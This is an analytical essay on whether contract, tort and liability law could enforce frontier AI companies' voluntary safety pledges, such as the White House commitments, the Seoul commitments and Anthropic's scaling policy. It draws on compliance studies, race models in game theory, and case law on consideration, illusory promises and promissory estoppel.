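# Can liability enforce AI companies' voluntary safety commitments when the harm exceeds what anyone can pay?

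## What AI companies have promised and what enforcement would mean

A voluntary commitment, or pledge, is a public promise about future conduct that the law did not require the company to make. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have made many pledges. They have promised to test models for dangerous abilities before release, to guard them against theft, to let outsiders check their safety work and, in some cases, to stop development if the risk grew too high. Most carry no penalty, though a company that breaks one can expect bad press and perhaps the loss of some customers and staff.

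Legal liability could give AI companies another reason to keep their promises, even while rivals pulled ahead, if they expected to pay heavily for breaking them. But many of the promises concern catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes its developers' control, and a company that caused one could owe far more than it owns. Whether liability would still change companies' behaviour when nobody could collect the full debt depends first on what they promised.

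### The main pledges

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) gave the White House eight commitments. Eight more companies joined that September, among them IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, list what the signatories took on:

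- red-teaming, which means attacking one's own model to find harmful abilities;
- sharing information about risks with governments and other companies;
- protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model (whoever copies them has the model);
- rewarding outsiders who report flaws;
- marking AI-generated sound and images;
- reporting publicly on what models can and cannot do;
- research on risks to society;
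- work on large social problems such as climate change and cancer.

The companies said they would follow these commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force. The July text covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market, so a company behind the leaders could have kept releasing models that the text didn't cover. In September the White House changed the text to cover models more powerful than the company's own best.

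The Frontier AI Safety Commitments went further ("frontier" models are the most capable at a given time). Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia signed them at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework stating what level of severe risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level. Each company set its own thresholds.

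Some companies already had such frameworks. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are similar. In their basic form, these frameworks say that if a model reaches a certain dangerous capability, the company must have certain safeguards in place before continuing. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, they later served as a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union.

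The most recent joint pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the accord's four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities and for attempts to hack into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

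Trump called the Accord "morally binding". The National Law Review points out that it has no penalties and no supervising agency, sets no standard for who may act as auditor, and lets the companies keep the audit reports private. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor and form the internal team by 31 December 2026, and would "aim" to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). There is little compliance to assess until those dates pass.

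### How well companies have kept their pledges

Wang and colleagues systematically scored all 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text, and counted only material the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers scored every item independently, and the whole team settled disagreements.

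The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%), Microsoft (73.3%), and Amazon and Meta (66.7% each). IBM was close to the average at 53.3%. Five companies tied at 36.7%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest with 13.3%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for those that signed in September.

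Scores varied even more from promise to promise. The average for securing model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34.4%, and eight companies scored zero. The average for marking AI-generated content was 92.2%, but this was inflated because companies that make no audio or image models passed automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 83.9%.

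A zero in this scheme means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which does not prove a breach. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish proof, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Secrecy is harder to justify for the reward schemes, because people can't respond to a bounty they haven't heard of. A lack of public evidence there probably does mean that the company had done little.

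High scores need the same caution, because they measure how far conduct matched the promises but not how much of that conduct the promises caused. Every company met the indicator for reporting its models' capabilities, but Wang and colleagues observe that the market clearly rewards such reporting, since it also serves as advertising. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

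Later evidence is more mixed. Delaware Public Media's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported on a third-party review that concluded the leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. Anthropic, however, set itself the target of building, by January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) at least as good as its paid outside testers. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists this as completed in October 2026, though that is the company's own assessment.

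### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made the most demanding promise, and its retreat from that promise is the best documented. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards were not ready, the company would pause. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a rewritten version 3.0, which no longer included the general pledge to pause.

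Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, keeps the new structure. Anthropic justifies it by citing a collective action problem. It argues that the total risk depends on every developer, and that if one paused while the others went on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but seems likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry, and declines to follow the recommendations alone. It describes its published safety targets as "not hard commitments but rather public goals".

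The policy still requires Anthropic to delay in two scenarios, both limited to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, and Anthropic will delay until its own precautions match theirs. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either scenario applies. It can also pause whenever it sees fit, as it clarified in April after readers found the February text unclear.

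The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's related "race to the top" argument, that a leading developer with good practices pulls the others up. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he replies that a company racing towards more powerful AI to set an example also induces the others to race, and that the example is still "woefully inadequate". He was not writing about the February change, but his objection about racing also applies to it. Anthropic treats its rivals' speed as a fact to which it must adapt, but on his account Anthropic's own speed is one of the causes.

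I think the collective action argument is serious and supports outside enforcement. A company that would be ruined by keeping a promise alone may be able to keep it if every competitor faces the same cost for breaking it. Anthropic makes a similar point, writing that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers. Private agreement among the companies is riskier because, as Crowell & Moring note, plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

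### Liability, damages, contract and tort

Liability is a legal duty, imposed by a court or an agency, to pay for a wrong or otherwise remedy it. Damages are money that a court orders the wrongdoer to pay to the person wronged. A fine goes to the state instead.

Private claims for damages come mainly from two branches of law. The first is contract law, which covers agreements that courts will enforce, usually because each side gave something in exchange. Suppose a hospital buys access to a model under a contract in which the developer promises that an outside auditor will test every new version. The developer skips an audit, so the hospital spends $2 million to do the testing itself. The hospital can sue for the $2 million because the developer owed it that audit.

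Tort law covers civil wrongs that do not depend on an agreement. If the same developer's model breaks into the computers of a firm that never dealt with the developer, the firm has no contract to rely on, but it may have a claim in negligence, the tort of causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. Pledges can matter indirectly to such a claim. The law firm Arnold & Porter observes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments such as the Accord can over time shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including companies that never signed.

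Many promises are self-enforcing, meaning that the promisor's own interests make it keep them. A liability-backed promise is one that the promisor keeps because breaking it would cost more in legal payments than it gains. For example, a developer might promise a six-week audit before each release when skipping the audit would bring in $200 million of extra profit. If angry customers would then leave and cost it $250 million, the promise is self-enforcing. If they would cost it only $50 million, the developer's gain from breach, meaning what it earns or saves by breaking the promise before any legal payment, is $150 million. The developer would then keep the promise only if it were sure to face a legal bill above $150 million.

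Events in November 2026 suggest that the market sometimes rewards caution. Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January to strengthen security and safeguards, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Its policy did not require the delay, and its chief executive, Amodei, said that no incident had prompted it. The company's shares rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. One rise in a share price is weak evidence, and a delay of some six weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than an open-ended pause. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Liability matters most for promises that require such large sacrifices, which investors and customers may well prefer the company to break.

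### The argument in five premises

The case for liability as an enforcer of safety pledges rests on five premises:

1. A legal duty exists: a contract, a rule of tort law or a statute obliges the company to do what it promised.
2. Someone can find the breach and prove it.
3. The sum due exceeds the gain from breach.
4. Claimants can collect that sum from the company or its insurers.
5. A claimant and a working court exist when the sum falls due.

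If all five conditions hold and the company knows it, breaking the promise costs more than keeping it. The threat of payment deters the company less, or not at all, if any one condition fails, even if the other four hold.

The record so far gives reason to question the premise that companies have a legal duty to keep these commitments. The Accord creates no legal requirement of its own, though some statutes now penalise developers that depart from their published frameworks. A company can also rewrite its own policy. Anthropic promises to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect, which could mean no advance notice. When it reviewed its first year under the policy in 2024, Anthropic (2026) found several small lapses, including a round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval to six months. The change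 may have been sensible, since the company argued that a longer interval would avoid rushed tests, but it also shows how easily a company can loosen a commitment it has just broken.

Vague wording also makes it hard to prove that a company broke a promise. Wang and colleagues' two scorers, reading the same documents, at first disagreed on 117 of the 480 items, and the researchers attributed much of this to vague wording. A judge would have little to measure in a promise to "empower" a safety team. But courts, unlike researchers, can order a company to hand over internal records.

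Greater harm makes some of the remaining premises easier to satisfy and others harder. The more harm a broken promise does, the more a court could award, so the award is more likely to exceed what the company gained by breaking the promise. But a larger award is also harder to collect, and beyond a certain point the company and its insurers run out of money to pay it. A still larger disaster could kill the people who would have sued, or leave no court able to hear the case.

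## When the threat of damages makes a promise worth keeping

A company that is thinking of breaking a promise can weigh its gain against a payment that it may never have to make. Let *p* be the probability that someone proves the breach, *D* the sum that claimants then collect, and *G* the gain from breach. A company that cares only about money keeps its promise if

*p* × *D* ≥ *G*

The developer in the earlier example stood to gain $150 million by skipping a six-week audit. If it thinks a claimant would have an even chance of proving the breach, the threat of damages deters it only if they are at least $300 million. If it puts the chance at one in ten, they must be at least $1.5 billion. The company decides based on its own estimate, so if it expects to escape liability, it is not deterred even if a court would in fact find every breach. Delay also weakens the threat, because a company that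 discounts future money at 10% a year treats $300 million due in five years as about $186 million today.

The size of the harm affects this condition only through *D*, and only if the law measures damages by harm. Suppose a statute sets a flat fine of $1 million for skipping the audit. The developer will skip it even if detection is certain, and the fine will be the same whether the untested model turns out harmless or helps someone start a pandemic.

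Suppose instead that the developer owes compensation for whatever injury follows. *D* can now be enormous, but *p* shrinks because no one can claim until the injury happens. If skipping the audit adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the expected payment is $100 million, and the developer still skips it. If it adds a 1 in 1,000 chance, the expected payment is $1 billion, which would be more than enough to deter the developer if any company could pay $1 trillion.

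### A race between two companies

The gain from breach also depends on what competitors do. Suppose two AI companies have promised each other to test every model fully before release. The invented figures below are profits in billions of dollars, with the first company's profit listed first.

| | Second company keeps | Second company breaks |
|---|---|---|
| **First company keeps** | 10, 10 | 2, 15 |
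| **First company breaks** | 15, 2 | 5, 5 |

A company that breaks its promise alone reaches the market early and takes most of the customers. If both companies break their promises, neither gets ahead, and both bear the costs of rushed products. Without a penalty, each company earns more by breaking its promise, whatever the other does (15 instead of 10 if the other keeps its promise, 5 instead of 2 if the other breaks it). Both therefore break their promises and earn 5 each, although they would have earned 10 each by keeping them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

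Now let each company that breaks its promise face an expected payment, *p* × *D*. Against a rival that keeps its promise, breaking brings an extra 5, so the expected payment must exceed 5 to deter it. Against a rival that breaks, breaking brings only an extra 3. Three ranges follow:

- Above 5, keeping the promise is the better choice whatever the rival does.
- Below 3, breaking it is the better choice whatever the rival does.
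- Between 3 and 5, each company does better to break if the other keeps, and to keep if the other breaks.

In the middle range, a company does better by doing the opposite of its rival. With an expected payment of 4, a company whose rival keeps its promise earns 11 by breaking its own and 10 by keeping it. If the rival breaks its promise, the company earns 1 by breaking its own and 2 by keeping it. A company that cannot tell what its rival will do should therefore keep its promise only if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to break. Probably one company will be careful and the other careless. That may not help much when the promise concerns a catastrophe, since one careless company could be enough to cause it.

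Contract law usually awards expectation damages, the sum that puts the promisee in the position it would have been in had the promise been kept. A company that kept its promise while its rival broke theirs earned 2 instead of 10, so it can claim 8. Since 8 × *p* must exceed 5, the claimant has to prove the breach more than 62.5% of the time. If the claimant could document only half of its lost profit, the award would be 4, and even certain proof would leave the companies in the middle range. If a breach is detected one time in four, the award would have to exceed 20, well beyond the claimant's loss.

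These thresholds, 3 and 5, stay the same whether the damages go to the state or to the rival. If the rival receives them, a company that keeps its promise while the other breaks its own collects damages on top of its payoff of 2. If both break their promises, their claims cancel out.

### Efficient breach and the harm to everyone else

Expectation damages are meant to deter only some breaches. Suppose the lone breaker could earn 19 instead of 15. After paying its rival 8, it would have 11, one more than if it had kept its promise. The rival would have its 2 plus 8 in damages, the 10 it expected. Together they would have 21 instead of 20. Economists call this an efficient breach, and many argue that the law should allow it because forcing performance would lose the extra 1.

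The argument works if the two parties are the only people affected. *Legal Remedies and Reputation as Solutions to Moral Hazard in Contracting* (Rogerson 1981) says that one purpose of contracts is to let the parties commit themselves to whatever maximises their joint return. That return doesn't include the public's losses. Suppose that releasing the untested model also adds one chance in 1,000 of a disaster that would cost outsiders $5 trillion, an expected loss of $5 billion. Counting everyone, the breach now leaves $16 billion instead of $20 billion. Yet the rival's loss is still $8 billion, so a court would still award $8 billion, and the company would still gain by breaking its promise. It would keep the promise only if it also expected to pay the outsiders' $5 billion, because the total of $13 billion would exceed its gain of $9 billion.

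A promise between competitors is also weak because the promisee can release the promisor. In the table, both companies prefer mutual restraint, so each has a reason to hold the other to its word. But if testing were only a cost to both, and each would earn 12 without it, they would release each other. Nobody with a right to sue would want to use it, and the public would bear the risk.

### Keeping promises without a court

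Companies keep many promises that no court would enforce. The economist Lester Telser analysed such self-enforcing agreements in 1980. Each party keeps to the agreement as long as it would gain less by cheating now than it would lose in future benefits if the other side then ended the agreement.

A similar condition applies to dealings with customers. Klein and Leffler (1981) argue in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* that a seller will keep its promises if its price is far enough above the costs it could recover by leaving the business. The future profit it would lose by cheating is then worth more than the gain. Such a price is usually above the perfectly competitive one, so fierce price competition weakens reputation as a safeguard. Reputation also works only if customers notice cheating. A firm that buys a coding assistant soon learns whether the code works,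 but can't easily learn whether the developer protects its model weights properly.

The two-company race can show how strong this force is. Suppose the companies face the same choice every year, and both keep their promises until one cheats, after which neither keeps its promise again. A company that cheats gains 5 once and loses 5 in every later year. If each company values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, those later losses are worth 45, so neither gains by cheating, even without a court.

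That result depends on the race continuing in later years. Suppose breaking the promise gives a company a head start that might end the race, so that it takes the whole market and earns 20 a year from then on. Keeping the promise forever is worth 100 today. Breaking it brings 15 now, plus later income worth 180 today if the head start proves decisive or 45 if it does not. Once the chance of a decisive win exceeds about 30%, breaking the promise is worth more on average. A company that expects to win outright therefore has little reason to care how rivals and customers would respond.

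How often AI races end this way is disputed. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that existing models mostly assume that the winner takes all, whereas advanced AI might support several coexisting products. If customers can switch easily, the head start is worth less and reputation matters more.

Two economic models from late 2026 reach different conclusions about whether rivals can restrain themselves. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time, while knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a fixed, slower rate. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end profits for both. If the risk is low, restraint cannot last, because either firm would gain by racing. If the risk is intermediate, racing and restraint are both stable,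 and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In one example, a leader whose rival will race regardless earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races too. If the risk is high, racing regardless of what happens is no longer stable.

Each firm is held back by the threat that if either stops going slowly, both will race forever. If that threat is credible, it sustains permanent restraint exactly when going slowly together pays each firm at least as much as racing together. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs the firms only their own profits. They note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms also bore some of society's losses, which liability is meant to make them do.

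Restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, because it can build up a lead before its rival reacts. Suppose safety knowledge advances at half the firms' top speed and progress stays hidden for six months. A firm that cheats then gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. At intermediate risk levels, restraint may survive only if the period of secrecy is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see value in outside evaluators who work inside the companies and report on unreleased models. These evaluators would also make it more likely that a breach could be proved in court.

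Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is more pessimistic. In his model, three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. A voluntary pledge to go slowly does not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. A racing lab accepts another month's delay only if it cuts the cumulative risk measure by 8.3 percentage points, while under a rule binding all three, a cut of 0.25 points would be enough. The contest for market leadership accounts for 7.5 of those 8.3 points. If one lab slowed to the pace of the common rule, the other two would slow only partly, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%. If the rule bound all three, the probability would be 6%.

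Gan uses those probabilities as a scenario, not as estimates. The large share he attributes to the contest also depends partly on his assumption that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research. When he starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, a racing lab's hurdle for accepting delay is about 7 times that of the common rule, down from 33 times. But his model disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh's mainly because his labs choose one pace and stick to it. They cannot watch each other and retaliate, so they lack the threat of retaliation that sustains restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Real companies can retaliate, but only if they find out in time that a rival has abandoned restraint.

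The time available may also shrink. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers a pause between two countries whose computing power keeps growing. The more computing power a country has, the faster it can gain a lead by secretly restarting. In his example, the country behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but under 6 months after two years. The pact holds for about 19 months, after which the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, and doubling it makes the pact unworkable from the start.

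### The decision to sign

Because these commitments are voluntary, a heavier penalty can change which companies sign as well as how signatories behave. Suppose signing brings a company goodwill worth 1 billion, and breaking the pledge would bring it 5 billion. Once it has signed, it can keep the pledge and forgo the 5 billion, or break it and face the expected payment in damages. Signing therefore costs the company the smaller of these two amounts.

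With an expected payment of 0.5, the company profits by signing the pledge and breaking it. With an expected payment of 2, it doesn't sign. With an expected payment of 6, it would keep the pledge if it signed, but that would cost it 5 for goodwill worth 1, so it still doesn't sign. Raising the expected payment stops the company from signing a pledge it would break, but doesn't make it do what the pledge requires. The company will sign and keep the pledge only if the expected payment and the benefit of signing are each at least 5.

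A company can also sign a pledge but ask for vaguer wording. If that cuts the chance of proving a breach from 50% to 10%, it cancels out a fivefold increase in the penalty. The joint AI pledges so far carry no penalties, so their lists of signatories are weak evidence of how many companies would accept binding ones.

In the two-company race, the same problem arises earlier, when the companies decide whether to sign. Suppose the penalty is high enough that any company that signs will keep its promise, while a company that stays out is not bound. If its rival signs, a company earns 15 by staying out and 10 by signing. If its rival stays out, the company earns 5 by staying out and 2 by signing. Each company earns more by staying out whatever its rival does, so neither signs, even if the courts work perfectly.

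A conditional pledge solves this. Each company promises to test fully, but only if the other makes the same promise. If both sign, both earn 10. If only one signs, its pledge never takes effect and both earn 5, as if neither had signed, so signing can no longer leave a company worse off.

AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' safety commitments, recommends such pledges for steps that would be costly and ineffective if one company took them alone. A company would promise to act if it were assured that all other frontier developers would too, and would explain what could assure it. Anthropic's promise to delay until its precautions match its competitors' is close to this.

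The drawback of conditional pledges is that a single holdout releases everyone else. A holdout becomes more likely as the condition covers more companies, and a condition that covers every frontier developer in the world may never be met. A condition limited to the two or three leaders would take effect more easily but leave room for the others to catch up.

Rewards are another way to bring companies in. Han (2021), in *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation*, compares rewards and punishments using evolutionary game theory, which studies populations whose members imitate whoever is doing better. Before playing a prisoner's dilemma, players choose whether to join an agreement to cooperate, and the two partners share a fee for joining. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1.

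Once the punishment is large enough to make members comply, compliance can prevail as long as the fee is below 2. A heavier punishment does not raise that limit, because players who don't join are never punished. Rewarding compliant members with 2 each raises it to 6. Spending part of the budget on rewarding players simply for joining can increase cooperation further, especially when the rest of the budget pays for punishment.

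Han assumes that a unit of reward costs the institution no more than a unit of punishment, and he notes that rewards become expensive when most players comply. A government might still find it worthwhile to reward companies that accept binding commitments, for example by reserving some public contracts for them. Sanctions are useful for driving out cheats. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022), an overview of his group's work, reports that players who propose agreements can get rid of fake committers by demanding high enough compensation for a breach.

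### An evolutionary model of safety pledges

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to an AI race. In its model, 100 developers meet in pairs and compete for a large prize. A safe developer pays for precautions in every round. An unsafe one skips them and, in the main example, moves 1.5 times as fast, but it may suffer a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned.

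In the model, outside help is needed only when the risk of disaster is between one third and about 78%. When the risk is lower, two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones because they finish 1.5 times as fast. In the middle range, both developers would do better if both were safe, but unsafe conduct spreads because an unsafe developer beats a safe rival to the prize. Above 78%, unsafe conduct is so dangerous that safe conduct spreads by itself.

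Developers can promise each other to be safe, and the promise takes effect only if both make it. The model includes five strategies:

- The enforcer makes the promise, keeps it if its partner promises too, and punishes a partner who cheats. It is unsafe towards anyone who refuses to promise.
- The free-rider behaves like the enforcer but leaves the punishing to others.
- The cheat promises and is unsafe anyway.
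- The open risk-taker refuses to promise and is unsafe.
- The independent refuses to promise and is safe anyway.

Punishment slows the cheat down. A peer that punishes the cheat also loses some of its own speed. In a variant of the model, an outside institution does the punishing, so there is no enforcer strategy.

Han and colleagues compared this arrangement with one that punishes all unsafe conduct, whether or not anyone has promised anything. Where the risk was low, this broader punishment suppressed risk-taking that the model counts as beneficial, if it was effective and slowed the punisher little. With voluntary promises, the open risk-takers escaped punishment and took over. In the middle range of risk, enforcers prevailed at the lower risks and independents at the higher ones. There was less unsafe conduct than under punishment alone, especially where punishing others slowed the punisher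 a lot. But some cheats survived when punishment slowed the punisher as much as the cheat. The institution produced similar results, though a weaker sanction left more unsafe conduct in the middle range.

The open risk-takers lose ground in the middle range even though nobody may punish them. Enforcers act safely with each other but unsafely towards open risk-takers, so anyone who refuses to promise always races against an unsafe rival. Much of the effect therefore comes from making the promise conditional, and punishment mainly keeps cheats from exploiting it. This supports conditional pledges more than heavy damages.

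Several assumptions limit how far the model applies to liability. Its punishment slows a developer down, whereas a rich company could pay a large damages award without losing speed. The model also assumes that developers see every violation and can respond in the next round. This amounts to setting the probability of proof in the deterrence condition at 100%, which is far from realistic for secret training runs.

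A more serious limitation for catastrophic risk is that, in the model, a risk-taker loses only its own earnings in a disaster and outsiders lose nothing. The claim that regulation can suppress beneficial risk-taking depends on this assumption. If each disaster also cost the public nine times the value of the prize, two safe developers would be the better outcome once the risk reached about 3%, instead of 33%. This would remove most of the range in which the model's results favor leaving risk-takers alone.

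The model's population is also unrealistic, since a few companies lead AI development and they do not meet in random pairs. Han and colleagues expect larger groups to give similar results but leave promises among several developers to future work. They also suggest that ordinary legal contracts could enforce the promises. In their model, each developer makes its promise to a particular competitor, which can check and punish it. But AI companies have made most of their pledges to governments or the public, so a competitor harmed by a breach may have no contract to sue under.

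## Whether a public pledge creates a duty that private parties can enforce

Anyone who wants damages for a broken safety pledge has to show that the company owed them a legal duty. In the United States, a plaintiff could base that duty on the promise itself, through contract law or two related doctrines. The plaintiff could instead sue in tort and use the pledge to show what the company should have done. State law governs most of these claims, and California's matters most because many leading developers are headquartered there.

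### Contract and the missing exchange

A contract normally requires consideration, meaning that each side gives or promises something in exchange for what the other offers. A company that makes a pledge to the public asks for nothing in return. The closest thing to a bargain would be a deal with the government, in which companies promise restraint and officials agree not to regulate. The White House made no such promise in 2023. According to the summary of *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, the administration announced in that document that it was developing an executive order and intended to pursue legislation.

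A promise to the whole world can form a contract if it asks for something in return. In the English case *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893), the company had advertised £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its inhaler as directed. Mrs Carlill used the inhaler, caught influenza and won her £100. She had done what the company asked, and its statement that it had deposited £1,000 with a bank helped persuade the judges that the offer was serious. An AI company could make a similar offer to its customers, but a general promise to test models doesn't ask anyone to do something in return.

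The company must also appear to accept legal consequences. American courts don't require proof that the promisor privately intended them, but they generally won't enforce a promise if its words or setting show that the parties did not intend it to be legally binding. The word "voluntary" doesn't settle this, since people enter nearly all contracts voluntarily. Trump's phrase "morally binding" hurts a plaintiff more, as does a line near the end of the Accord, quoted by the National Law Review, which suggests that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Readers would naturally infer from that line that the signatories did not think they had already bound themselves.

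### Three sentences in front of a judge

A court won't enforce even a bargained-for promise if it can't tell what the promise requires. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, treats terms as certain enough if they let a court decide whether a breach occurred and what remedy to give. Sentences from the Accord, the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's policy vary widely in how well they meet this test.

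The Accord's central sentence begins "we believe each company should" and then sets out the four layers of controls and audits. Read literally, it states an opinion, so a signatory that never hired an auditor would not have contradicted it. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* criticizes this wording. Its writer, whose team negotiated binding agreements for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, says any government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from such an agreement as unfalsifiable and use "will" or "shall" instead. "Will" appears only at the end of the Accord, where the companies promise to meet regularly to establish standards, which a company could do by sending someone to the meetings.

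The follow-up that the White House announced in December is far more definite. Each company promises to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and a judge could establish whether it had done so. That promise would still not be given in exchange for anything, and it doesn't say how good the auditor must be.

In the Seoul text, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. This is a real promise about conduct, but each company sets its own thresholds, so what it promised depends on a second document. If that document describes a dangerous capability in testable terms, expert witnesses can argue over whether a model had it. If the company never published a threshold, it broke a separate promise to do so, and the court has no standard for judging whether it broke this one. The Seoul text also lets the companies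 change their approaches, as long as they explain the changes publicly.

In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Courts routinely apply words like "reasonable", so "acceptable" is not too vague for them to apply. The company would breach the promise on any reading if it classified a model as dangerous and then trained it with none of the listed safeguards in place. If the safeguards were in place but experts disagreed about whether they were strong enough, a plaintiff would have little chance of winning.

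An earlier version of the policy set a three-month testing deadline, which Anthropic once missed by three days. That breach would be easy to prove, but it probably harmed no one. Companies can make precise promises about dates and reports because they control them. The promises that matter most, those about the risk of a catastrophe, tend to be the hardest to enforce because companies have no agreed way to measure that risk.

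Under English law, a statement of "policy" may also fail to bind the company that makes it. In *Kleinwort Benson v Malaysia Mining Corporation* (1989), a parent company refused to guarantee its subsidiary's debts but told the bank in a letter that its policy was to ensure the subsidiary could pay them. The subsidiary collapsed and the bank sued. The Court of Appeal held that the letter truthfully described the parent's policy at the time and did not promise to keep it. A company that calls its safety promises a "policy" or a "framework" could raise the same defence.

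### The right to change the promise

If a company can change its promise whenever it likes, a court may decide that the promise is illusory, meaning that the company never promised anything. This is a serious problem for safety frameworks, which companies revise often and sometimes without advance notice.

Employment law provides a partial answer. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the company had a policy of offering managers job security as long as its business plan did not materially suffer. It dropped the policy without claiming that this had happened, and managers sued. The Supreme Court of California held that an employer may end such an open-ended policy, but only after a reasonable time, with reasonable notice and without taking away benefits that employees have already earned.

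A court that applied the same approach to an AI company could hold it to the old version of its pledge until the new one took effect, and could find a change too sudden if it took effect the day it was announced. However, the managers had worked for Pacific Bell in return for what it offered, while members of the public have given an AI company nothing comparable.

### Reliance in place of a bargain

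Promissory estoppel can make a promise enforceable without an exchange. Under section 90 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a plaintiff must show four things:

- the company made a promise;
- it should reasonably have expected the promise to lead someone to act, or to refrain from acting;
- the promise had that effect;
- only enforcement can avoid injustice.

Plaintiffs will usually have most trouble proving that the pledge affected what they did. A person who catches an engineered disease has probably never read the Seoul commitments and would have acted the same without them. A business customer has a better case if it chose a developer because the developer promised audits, and therefore skipped its own. But business contracts commonly state that the written terms are the whole agreement, which makes it hard to argue that the customer reasonably relied on a promise from the developer's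 website.

Governments may also rely on pledges by putting off legislation. Charter Township of Ypsilanti argued that it had relied on General Motors' statements about jobs when it granted the company tax relief for its Willow Run factory. When General Motors decided to move the work to Texas, the trial judge ordered it to keep production at the plant. The Michigan Court of Appeals reversed that order in 1993, holding that the company's hopeful statements were not a promise. Legislators who shelved an AI bill because companies had signed voluntary commitments would face the same objection, and a court could also respond that they are free to pass the bill.

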